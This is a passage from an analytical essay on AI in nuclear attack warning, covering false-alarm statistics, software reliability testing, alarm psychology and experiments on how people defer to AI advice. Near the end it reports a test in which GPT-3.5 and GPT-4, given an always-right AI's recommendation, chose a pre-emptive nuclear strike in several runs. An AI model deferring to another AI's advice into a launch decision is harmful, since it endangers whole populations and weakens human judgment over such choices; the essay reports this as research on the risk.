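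Scharre's argument combines two problems that the formula helps to separate. The lack of data from nuclear wars mostly makes the hit rate uncertain, which has a limited effect on how far to believe an alarm. The novelty of a crisis makes the false-alarm rate uncertain too, which can completely change how far to believe it. So the second half of the argument seems stronger than the first, at least where the danger is a false alarm.

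The formula also shows how a better peacetime record could lead to a larger error in a crisis. Suppose an AI filter cuts serious false alarms in peacetime from one a year to one a decade. Officers who assumed the same rate in a crisis would give an alarm an 84 percent chance of being real. If the filter produced false alarms at a rate of three a year under crisis conditions, the right figure would be 15 percent. Officers who made the same mistake with the old system would have said 34 percent, a much smaller error.

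Nobody knows whether a filter would behave this way. A rocket plume looks the same in a crisis, and some of the machine's work would be no harder than usual. But the surrounding activity would change, with forces dispersing, unusual test launches and perhaps deliberate jamming. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) also treats the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key challenge. Its example is American Patriot missile defenses, which shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were involved. Those were false alarms in wartime, but without a peacetime rate for comparison, they can't show that the war made false alarms more frequent.

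Scharre also said that humans can respond flexibly to new conditions and "AI can't". This no longer holds for AI in general, because current general-purpose models solve many problems unlike those they were trained on. It is still a reasonable worry about a narrow program that compares tracks with profiles of known missiles, the kind of AI closest to use in missile warning.

Mineiro's point still holds, but extra minutes make an alarm more believable only if someone uses them for a check that could show the alarm is false.

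### Some alarms are stronger than others

The analysis so far has treated every alarm the same, but officers also see the number of missiles, their launch points and tracks, and whether the sensors agree. The formula still works if h becomes the share of attacks that would produce exactly the pattern they see, and f becomes the yearly rate at which that pattern appears without an attack. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the pattern is during an attack than without one.

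In the crisis example, the average alarm had a 34 percent chance of being real. A pattern ten times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm would raise that chance to 84 percent, and one ten times as likely in a false alarm would lower it to 5 percent. On an ordinary night, a pattern would have to be about 100 times as likely in an attack to raise the chance to 50 percent. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* turns this comparison into a formal decision rule, called a likelihood ratio test.

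The alarm of June 3, 1980, was weak evidence of an attack, because almost no real attack would produce such erratic numbers. The false alarm of November 1979 was much stronger evidence, because it showed the pattern of an all-out attack. To judge how strong, an officer had to know what else could produce that pattern, and few people would have thought to include simulated data entering the live computers. An officer who overlooked this might have wrongly concluded that the pattern would essentially never appear without an attack.

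The lack of a real attack in the record also matters more here than it did in the simple formula. A decent system's overall hit rate is probably between a half and one, but the share of attacks that would look like five missiles from one country could be almost zero or quite large. A warning of five missiles is almost certainly a false alarm if the enemy would only ever attack with everything it has, but it could be exactly what to expect if the enemy might begin with a small strike on command centers. Past false alarms can't show which kind of attack an enemy would choose, and an attacker who understands the warning system has every reason to choose a pattern that officers would dismiss.

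### Why more testing does not settle it

Engineers faced the same limits with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a common aviation requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails about once in ten billion hours. Seeing one failure would take 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

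Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which programmers removed six bugs from a program, one after another, and its failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent. They extended the trend and calculated that the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 bugs were removed. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures.

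One false alarm a century, or roughly one in 900,000 hours, is a much looser standard and falls within Butler and Finelli's category of "moderate reliability". Demonstrating it still takes 300 years, because a warning system can only be tested against confusing events as they occur in the world.

The hit rate should, in theory, be easier to test. Butler and Finelli show that a system that rarely has to act can be tested quickly if each test is short. By the rule of three, 300 simulated attacks without a miss would demonstrate a hit rate of at least 99 percent, and a computer could probably run them in a night. The difficulty is making the simulated attacks resemble the ones an enemy would carry out.

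Engineers also hope to gain reliability by combining several imperfect systems. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, and independently, then two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can verify the independence. In one of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence would imply a joint failure about once in ten billion hours. If joint failures actually occurred once in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years, most likely see none, and wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

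Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that programs written by separate teams can still fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, proposes using several AI algorithms trained on different data. This would probably help, but if the same odd rocket could fool them all, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks. Satellites and radars differ more from each other, since satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves. But the errors in 1979 and 1980 arose in computers that processed data from both.

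Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple rule for how much confidence a clean record justifies. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for some period without failure should give it a 50 percent chance of running that long again. After ten years without a serious false alarm, the observer should therefore give the system a 50 percent chance of going another ten years without one, and a 9 percent chance of going another hundred. To be much more confident than that, the observer needs to have had strong grounds for confidence before the test began.

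They add that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that engineers had no way to calculate it for one environment from tests in another. If a crisis counts as a different environment, ten clean years of peace don't justify the even bet.

### Starting from prior evidence

Later researchers have tried to use as much as possible of what an assessor knows before testing starts, such as the quality of the design or the success of earlier products. A full statistical treatment requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a method that requires probabilities for only a few broad ranges of failure rates. The method then finds the most pessimistic forecast consistent with those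 probabilities and the test results.

This caution greatly increases the number of correct responses needed. In the main example, an assessor who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 correct responses in a row to be 99 percent confident that the next 46 will also be correct. An assessor who commits only to three broad ranges, chosen to agree with the same starting belief, needs between about 39,000 and 47,000. For longer forecasts at lower confidence, the number rises to almost 52,000. With some choices of ranges, no number of later correct responses is enough to restore the claim after a single failure.

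A clean record supports a stronger conclusion if the assessor has good reason to think the software may contain no faults at all. Each success then strengthens that belief, and the pessimistic forecast rises toward certainty. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* (2018) suggests that the belief could come from the failure-free operation of similar systems that the same developers built in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini had earlier calculated that after ten successful products out of ten, an observer who started with no opinion should give the eleventh a 92 percent chance of success. That is encouraging but far below the confidence that a nuclear warning system needs. Earlier attack warning systems also raised false alarms, so they do not provide a failure-free record.

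These methods are best suited to detecting launches, because crews have plenty of cases. At 12 missiles a day, the rate on quiet shifts, a new system that missed no launches would reach 4,602 correct detections in about 13 months and 47,000 in about eleven years. These figures assume that each launch is an independent test, but ten launches of the same missile from the same site are not independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can have a significant effect on the result.

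## What do people learn from alarms that have always been false?

When an alarm sounds, watch officers judge it by whether it looks right or wrong to them, not by working through Bayes' theorem. That impression comes largely from earlier alarms, none of which turned out to be a nuclear attack. Psychologists have studied how this kind of experience affects people, though mostly in students, airport screeners and air traffic controllers rather than missile crews. The effects they found are not all in the same direction.

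### When a hunch deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about professional intuition. Kahneman had spent a career showing how it fails, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The situation must contain cues that reliably go with what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. A nurse in a newborn ward can sense an infection before the blood test shows it, because infected infants look different and the nurse has seen many of them. A stock trader can't learn to predict share prices this way, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

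Recognizing a rocket launch meets both conditions, because plumes follow physical laws and crews at Buckley see at least six missiles a shift. Recognizing a false alarm meets them fairly well too, since officers usually learn within minutes that no missiles are coming. Recognizing a nuclear attack fails the second condition, because nobody has practiced on a real one. Judging whether someone means a launch as a nuclear attack may fail the first as well. A warning assessment involves work like that of both photo interpreters and intelligence analysts. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, which lists photo interpreters among those who develop real expertise and intelligence analysts among those who perform poorly.

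Kahneman and Klein call this mixture "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm in most professions. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Experts have trouble seeing where their skill ends, because an unfounded hunch feels the same as a sound one. Confidence depends more on whether the information is consistent than on whether it is good, so weak reports that repeat one another can make people very confident. In November 1979 several command posts saw the same simulated attack on their screens, so the agreement between them should not have made anyone more confident that the attack was real.

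The feedback also doesn't distinguish an officer who dismisses alarms after careful checks from one who dismisses them out of habit. Both have been right every time, and thirty years of false alarms would not show which of them could recognize an attack.

Klein is somewhat hopeful that experts can notice when a case fits no familiar pattern. Officers did this in June 1980, when the number of missiles on their screens kept changing at random. But noticing this doesn't much help an officer who has never seen an attack tell a real one from a new kind of malfunction, because both would look unlike anything the officer remembers.

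Having an algorithm make the judgment does not remove the difficulty. Kahneman and Klein say that building one requires a set of similar cases and a measurable outcome, and attack warning has no cases of real attacks.

Crews also need to learn which part of a system was wrong. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people playing a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defense. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, players divided their aircraft between the two tasks, and they learned their final score at the end. They changed their strategy more after bad games than after good ones, but often could not tell which decisions had hurt them, and tended to blame one of the advisers. This was a small study of a game, but a warning chain with a track filter, data-fusion software and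 human analysts would have more parts that could be blamed. In 1980, NORAD was still looking for the fault when the second false alarm occurred.

### The cry-wolf effect

People who have heard many false alarms may stop responding to real ones. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested this in the experiments behind *Cry Wolf* (1984) by threatening volunteers with an electric shock. In one version, three warnings preceded the shock, and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so at the first warning, and Breznitz suspected that the timing of this decision was the key to how fear and protective action are related. Attack warnings also arrive in stages, first from satellites and then from radars. If officers decide equally early, the later warnings may change fewer minds than the designers intended.

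In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering about a quarter of all alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered every alarm or none.

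Matching works badly because a student who answers a quarter of the alarms, with no way of telling which are true, will catch only a quarter of the real problems. On an ordinary night, an attack alarm has a less than 1 percent chance of being real, so an officer who matched would respond to fewer than one alarm in a hundred, and therefore to fewer than one real attack in a hundred. NORAD's rules guard against this by giving officers no choice about whether to respond. In the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater counted, officers convened 3,703 routine conferences, presumably doubting that any of them would reveal an attack.

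False alarms can also slow people down. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) found that operators responded more slowly when fewer of the warnings were true.

In July 2012, guards at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, where the United States stores weapons-grade uranium, ignored an alarm set off by real intruders because the system produced hundreds of false alarms a month. The intruders were three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun. Guards inside the building heard them hammering on the wall and took it for maintenance work.

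The best field evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts warning that two aircraft were getting too close, at five American facilities. Of these alerts, 47 percent were false. Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones, were no slower to answer them, and did not let more aircraft get too close. Controllers had often already turned an aircraft before the alert sounded.

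That last finding probably explains the others. Controllers watch the same aircraft as the software does, so they can judge an alert for themselves. They also get many true alerts. A warning officer can check one sensor against another but has no independent view of the missiles, and has never had a true alert of an attack on North America. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a closer numerical match, a system in West African airspace where 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false, but even those controllers had two true alerts.

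These studies suggest that false alarms do the most harm when people are busy with something else and cannot easily check the alarm. A quick, independent way to check alarms may therefore protect a missile crew from the cry-wolf effect better than slightly reducing the number of false alarms would.

### Heeding alarms and trusting silence

Someone can ignore a smoke detector that goes off whenever they make toast and still trust its silence enough to sleep soundly. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) calls acting on an alarm "compliance" and taking silence as a sign of safety "reliance", a narrower use of that word than the usual one. Later researchers proposed that false alarms weaken compliance, making people slower to heed the next alarm, while missed events weaken reliance, making them less willing to trust silence.

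Attack warning systems have produced many false alarms but no missed nuclear attacks. If those researchers are right, experience can make officers less willing to heed alarms but can do little to reduce their trust that silence means no attack is under way. Quiet days don't justify that trust, because they don't test whether the system would detect an attack.

Laboratory work on first failures suggests how people might behave if that trust were misplaced. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had people watch over automation that failed just once in a session. People with several tasks to manage were less likely to notice the failure, and they did worse when it came late in the session than when it came early. The comparable failure for a warning crew is an attack that raises no alarm. The crew would have to notice it from other evidence,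 such as losing contact with a radar site or a report of an explosion, after decades in which the absence of an alarm had always meant there was no attack. Software that removes false tracks adds another way for this to happen, because the crew would not see a real missile if the software discarded its track.

Organizations can develop the same lopsided habits as their officers. In *Bolt Out of the Blue* (War on the Rocks, 2018), Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, a naval officer and a nuclear scientist at the National Defense University, describe what insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome" in satellite systems that detect nuclear explosions. To eliminate false alarms, designers may program ground stations to report an explosion only if several sensors agree, which makes the system more likely to miss a real explosion.

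Suppose two sensors respond independently, and each detects 90 percent of explosions. If either one can trigger a report, the system catches 99 percent. If both must agree, it catches 81 percent. The stricter rule may still be worthwhile. If each sensor also responded to 1 percent of harmless events, requiring agreement would cut false reports from about 2 percent of those events to 0.01 percent. But managers will see the drop in false reports, and without a nuclear explosion they will not see that the system would miss more real ones, so the only complaints they receive will be about false alarms.

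### Looking for something that hardly ever appears

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, and that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-screening game found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

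Researchers offer several explanations for why people miss rare targets. Searchers who expect to find nothing give up sooner, sometimes look straight at the target and reject it, and stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens each. The T appeared on half the screens for one group and on a tenth for the other. After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked participants whether their thoughts had strayed. Most of the difference in misses between the groups seemed to come from mind wandering, which surprised the researchers.

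How much this effect matters for missile warning depends on whether people or computers do the searching. Computers pick out most tracks, and 1,400 missiles would be hard to overlook, so the effect is more of a worry for a small or strange attack, and for an operator who sorts real launches from clutter. Northrop Grumman's track filter might help that operator. If operators saw every track, the filter would raise the share of real missiles from roughly 0.08 percent to 0.4 percent. That is above the range where players of the screening game did worst, and about the rate of cancers in breast screening, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts at three or four per 1,000 women. Real missiles would still be rare, and the benefit would disappear if the filter removed a real missile.

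Missile crews use a second observer, but the evidence that this reduces missed targets is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing slower responses. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and it also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, got a better result by scattering the extra targets through the task. Their 102 students searched 250 screens for a T, which was present on a tenth of them. Adding 50 screens with known targets and feedback, scattered or in a block, improved detection of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. But when the targets were Ts and Os, people improved mainly on whichever letter appeared more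 often in the added screens. The benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common rather than from the feedback.

For warning crews, this would mean inserting realistic simulated attacks into ordinary shifts. Airport screening software already does something similar by adding images of guns and explosives to the X-rays of passengers' bags. But missile warning centers have a strong reason not to copy this practice, because simulated attack data caused the false alarm of November 1979.

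Rarity can also make people too ready to see a threat. In prevalence-induced concept change, people broaden a category as clear examples of it become scarce, so they begin to count milder cases. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts this with the usual finding, that scarcity reduces both hits and false alarms, and examines the role of feedback. An officer whose alarms are regularly shown to be false gets feedback that should keep the category from broadening. Intelligence analysts who look for signs of hostile intent get much less feedback, so they may be more prone to this error, as the KGB's analysts perhaps were in the early 1980s.

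### Would officers explain away a real attack?

In War on the Rocks, Nuño and Standley take their main example from Pearl Harbor. On the morning of December 7, 1941, two privates at a radar station in Hawaii saw more than 50 aircraft approaching from 137 miles away. One of them, Joseph Lockard, had never seen such a large group on the screen. He checked the equipment, found no fault and called headquarters, which replied that the aircraft were friendly B-17 bombers. Nuño and Standley think today's officers would also look for a harmless explanation, because those officers consider a surprise nuclear attack very unlikely. An enemy could supply one, for instance by spreading a story that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite.

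Looking for a harmless explanation is usually correct, because nearly all alarms are false. An officer who believed every one would endanger the world. Officers were right to explain away every false alarm in 1979 and 1980. Pearl Harbor is also a selective example, because historians rarely write about mornings when the radar blip was a friendly bomber. A flight of B-17s was in fact due on the morning of the attack.

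Both sides can be right, because doubting an alarm is different from neglecting to check it. Headquarters had good grounds to think the aircraft were friendly, but a dozen bombers were due and the radar showed more than 50. Asking about the size of the group would have taken one more minute on the telephone. Officers who are right to doubt alarms still have good reason to check them, since a one-minute check is worth making even if it has a one in a hundred chance of mattering.

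Officers who sensibly discount alarms in peacetime can wrongly do the same in a crisis, when the same alarm can be far more believable. An officer who has seen hundreds of false alarms in peacetime has learned only how often alarms are false in peacetime. No officer on duty today has handled enough alarms in a nuclear crisis to learn the rate for crises.

War on the Rocks warns that an adversary could also cause false alarms on purpose, so that officers who had been misled by them would hesitate over a real one. More false alarms would make the next alarm less likely to be real, so an officer would have good reason to discount it, as the enemy intended. The odds change if officers suspect the false alarms are deliberate, because a run of them would then be a sign that someone was preparing an attack. To recognize this, officers would need to find out why each alarm was false.

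### The officer and the president

Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, found that people tended to give rare events too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learned from experience. Participants chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64 percent took the certain loss, compared with 28 percent of those who had to discover the odds by pressing buttons that produced sample outcomes.

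Part of the explanation is that small samples often miss rare events by chance. Someone who draws ten times from a gamble with a 10 percent chance of a loss has a 35 percent chance of never seeing the loss. If the risk of attack were 1 percent a year, an officer would have an even higher chance, 74 percent, of finishing a thirty-year career without seeing one. A career without an attack is therefore weak evidence that the risk is below 1 percent a year, though it probably feels like strong evidence.

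Warning officers experience the false alarms firsthand, so most of these effects tend to make them doubt the next alarm. People respond less strongly to an alarm after false ones, easily miss rare targets, and give little weight to an event that has never happened. Training and procedure counteract this, but War on the Rocks reports that many crew members don't believe in the surprise attacks they rehearse.

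A president is in nearly the opposite position, because NORAD's officers try to stop false alarms before they reach the White House. The better they do this, the less a president learns from experience about how often the system is wrong. A president who did get the call would know the risk only from briefings, and people tend to give rare events too much weight when they learn about them that way. The call would also be more credible than an ordinary alarm, because it would have passed checks that stopped the others. To judge how much more credible, the president would need to know how many false alarms could pass the same checks, and is unlikely to have learned that from experience.

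One false alarm would not necessarily make a leader complacent either. In January 2018 a mistaken text message told people in Hawaii that a ballistic missile was coming. According to UC Irvine, Nickolas Jones and a colleague analyzed more than a million tweets by people who probably lived there and found that many stayed anxious after learning the message was false. Residents are not heads of government, but they too had experienced such an alarm only once. The cry-wolf effect depends on repeated false alarms, and presidents have experienced hardly any.

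NORAD's commander has to describe the officers' experience to the president. An officer's excessive doubt and a president's excessive alarm might partly cancel out, but nobody could count on that, particularly when the commander's grade includes no number that either of them could correct.

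## How far do officers follow AI advice in experiments?

Besides raising an alarm, an AI system could give an officer a probability of attack or recommend a response, which the officer would then have to accept or reject. Researchers have tested this kind of choice in experiments, mostly on civilians but more recently on cadets, senior officers and other military personnel.

People can make two opposite mistakes with machine advice. Automation bias means following the advice despite contrary evidence, or instead of using other available evidence. It includes errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice in favor of one's own judgment, despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin,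 2026) gives the American warship *Vincennes* as an example of algorithm aversion. In its account, the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

Both definitions assume that someone knows how reliable the machine is. Experimenters usually do, because they decide when the advice will be wrong. In attack warning, nobody could say whether an officer who doubted an AI's "90 percent" was averse or sensible. The experiments are still useful because they show what people rely on when they have little or no track record to judge by.

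### One sentence about testing

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from an airplane's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants made ten identifications, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after they answered, and they could keep their answer or switch. The experimenters described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

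The AI adviser took no part in the practice rounds, so participants had never seen it be right or wrong. They had to judge it from one sentence about its testing and what they already thought about AI.

How often people switched after AI advice depended a good deal on their background and prior views. The estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The sentence about testing had a substantial effect only on people who already trusted AI more than average. Switching also varied with skill, from more than 25 percent among people who got every practice round wrong to 18 percent among those who got every round right. The survey dates from 2022,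 and many people have gained experience with AI since, so the rise and fall in switching across experience levels is probably more informative than the percentages.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Young public |
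|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice, overall | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched, adviser described as AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched, adviser described as human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Switched, adviser "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched, adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Cadets switched only slightly more than half as often as the civilians. The paper doesn't explain why its summary statistics list higher overall rates (14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians), but the ratio is similar. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference in either group. The description of the adviser's testing made almost no difference to the civilians, but cadets switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested.

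Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and in one respect it was. The advice was right only about half the time, no better than chance, so a cadet who could identify most of the airplanes unaided would have done best to ignore it. The cadets came closer to doing that. But the statement that the adviser had been tested was equally worthless, because a "tested" adviser was wrong as often as an untested one. Cadets who gave it weight were trusting a claim about a record they had never seen. That is sensible in everyday life, where testing usually does make products better, but an attack warning system described as tested could have been tested only on simulated attacks.

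To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's answer against the airplane's features. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent, but the totals seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. The researchers' adjusted estimate is that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

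The paper also reports a great deal of algorithm aversion, with cadets rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent. These figures are probably too high. The paper describes the analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted someone's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and an AI adviser in four rounds out of nine, would have received AI advice about 524 times, and the analysis covers 516 rounds. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, and keeping a correct answer in those rounds is not aversion.

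It is unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI and were much better at the task, but the gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for both. Kahn and colleagues suspect military training but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets also answered three years later than the civilians, who came from nine countries.

Two features of the task limit how far its results apply to attack warning. Anyone who doubted the adviser could look at the airplane again, whereas a warning officer can see the missiles only through sensors. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, not errors of omission such as a crew trusting a silent system during an attack.

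### What senior officers say would earn their trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports on an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. These officers are much more senior than cadets. Most were between 36 and 55 years old, and the military will draw its generals and admirals from this group. The sample was small, with nearly 100 usable responses according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which appears to describe the same survey. That article also cautions that the officers do not represent the US military as a whole.

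Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which presents invented cases whose features vary at random so that the researcher can estimate each feature's effect separately. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war against a peer adversary. The officers rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

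| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest level, instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum, instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Regulation | International, instead of none | +0.09 |
| Autonomy | Full, instead of partial human control | −0.09 |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection, instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Purpose | Protection, instead of strikes | +0.05 (weak evidence) |
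| Contribution to the mission | High, instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Platform | Ground, air or space | No clear effect |
| Other users | Rivals, allies or partners | No clear effect |

The ninth feature was the number of soldiers the technology saved. Average trust was lowest, at 0.58, when it saved almost none. Officers also trusted AI less when people operated it manually than when people and the machine shared control, so more human involvement did not always increase their trust.

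Civilian deaths, a result of using the technology, had by far the largest effect on officers' trust. Lushenko could tell the officers what that result had been, but nobody can tell them how an attack warning system performs in a nuclear attack. They would have to judge it by other features, such as claimed precision, human control and regulation. International regulation raised trust almost as much as moving from moderate to maximum precision did. An officer might reasonably take regulation as a sign that somebody competent has checked the system, but regulators would have no real attacks to check it against either.

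Some officers' general attitudes to machines seemed to outweigh any evidence. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," so that officer's trust would not be calibrated even if an AI had a perfect record.

The survey measured what officers said about trust, not whether they would rely on the technology. It also provides less evidence about strategic decisions than its title suggests, because the scenarios described a new technology in the field rather than advice to leaders in a crisis. Lushenko argues that officers probably weigh similar considerations at every level of war, and suggests that scholars who disagree could rerun the survey with strategic scenarios. That would be worth doing, because judging whether an AI will kill civilians in a strike is quite different from judging whether its warning is true.

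### Four correct answers

The experiment that most resembles attack warning comes from Tao Burga's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*. The thesis describes putting 113 people through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. Burga wrote it at Brown University, according to *Tao Burga*, a profile page from IAPS, where Burga became a fellow.

Participants saw 25 warning indicators for each crisis, such as a sudden near-silence in North Korean communications. They had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data. Burga had written these assessments to suit the experiment.

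The first four crises were practice, and after each one participants learned whether North Korea had launched. For one group the AI's assessments were right all four times, but for another the AI once gave an absurdly high risk for a calm situation. In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

Of the people whose AI had always been right, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 8.8 percent of those with no AI and 9.1 percent of those whose AI had failed once. These percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, which add up to 113, so the numbers who launched seem to have been 11, 3 and 4. With so few people, the true rate for the first group could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to almost a half. Burga reports that the difference between that group and the other two is statistically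 significant.

Four successes were therefore enough to make some people launch nuclear weapons when the indicators gave them little reason to. We don't know whether one or two would have been enough. The AI's assessment supposedly drew on the same 25 indicators that participants could see, so a disagreement between the AI and the indicators was a reason to check the indicators again, though participants had less than two minutes to do so.

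Some deference after four successes is reasonable. For an observer who started with no opinion, the calculation that gives a 92 percent chance of success after ten successes out of ten gives an 83 percent chance that the AI will be right a fifth time. After three successes and one failure, the figure is 67 percent. The drop is modest, but the launch rate fell back to the level of people with no AI. People may have overreacted to a single failure. Or they may have learned something specific, because the failure in the practice rounds was a false alarm in a calm situation and the fifth crisis looked like another one. If so, training crews with planted failures of this kind might not prepare them for an AI that misses an attack.

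The AI's estimate may also have had an unusually strong effect. Across the five crises, people tended to launch once their own estimate of the risk passed roughly 61 percent, so anyone who adopted the AI's 67 percent would have been just above that threshold. The AI also recommended a strike, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the estimate from that of the recommendation.

NORAD's officers resemble the group whose AI had failed, because they have experienced false alarms, while a president is more like the group whose AI had always been right. An AI filter that removed nearly all peacetime false alarms could make the officers more like the second group too. Burga's result is a small laboratory version of Scharre's warning about good peacetime records, in the debate that Breaking Defense covered. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which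 found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Burga acknowledges the study's limits. Sixty-eight percent of participants reported no significant relevant expertise, 9 percent had a military affiliation, and the average age was 27. The study tested their deference in only one crisis, and a survey can't reproduce the fear and pressure of a real one. It also had no group with a human adviser, so participants might have deferred just as much to a human analyst who had been right four times. The West Point results make that quite plausible, since cadets and civilians treated AI and human advisers almost alike.

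Burga lists reasons real leaders might defer less, including greater vigilance when the stakes are high and more reluctance to use nuclear weapons. But they might also defer more, because they would be under greater stress, could face thousands of indicators instead of 25, and might have years of good experience with the system. The experiment was easier than real life in that participants learned after every practice crisis whether an attack had come, while a real system's record includes no attacks.

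Burga also gave the test to two long-outdated language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from an AI that had always been right, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. These results are little evidence of how current models would behave, but anyone planning to have one AI check another's warnings would want to run the same test on them.

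Horowitz describes a longer version of this process in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. People often expect too much of a new technology at first, may later trust it less than it deserves, and may eventually learn what it can do. In attack warning, hype can lead users to trust a system too much, and false alarms can then lead them to trust it too little, but their expectations can come to match its actual performance only on false alarms.

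### Soldiers who preferred a human source

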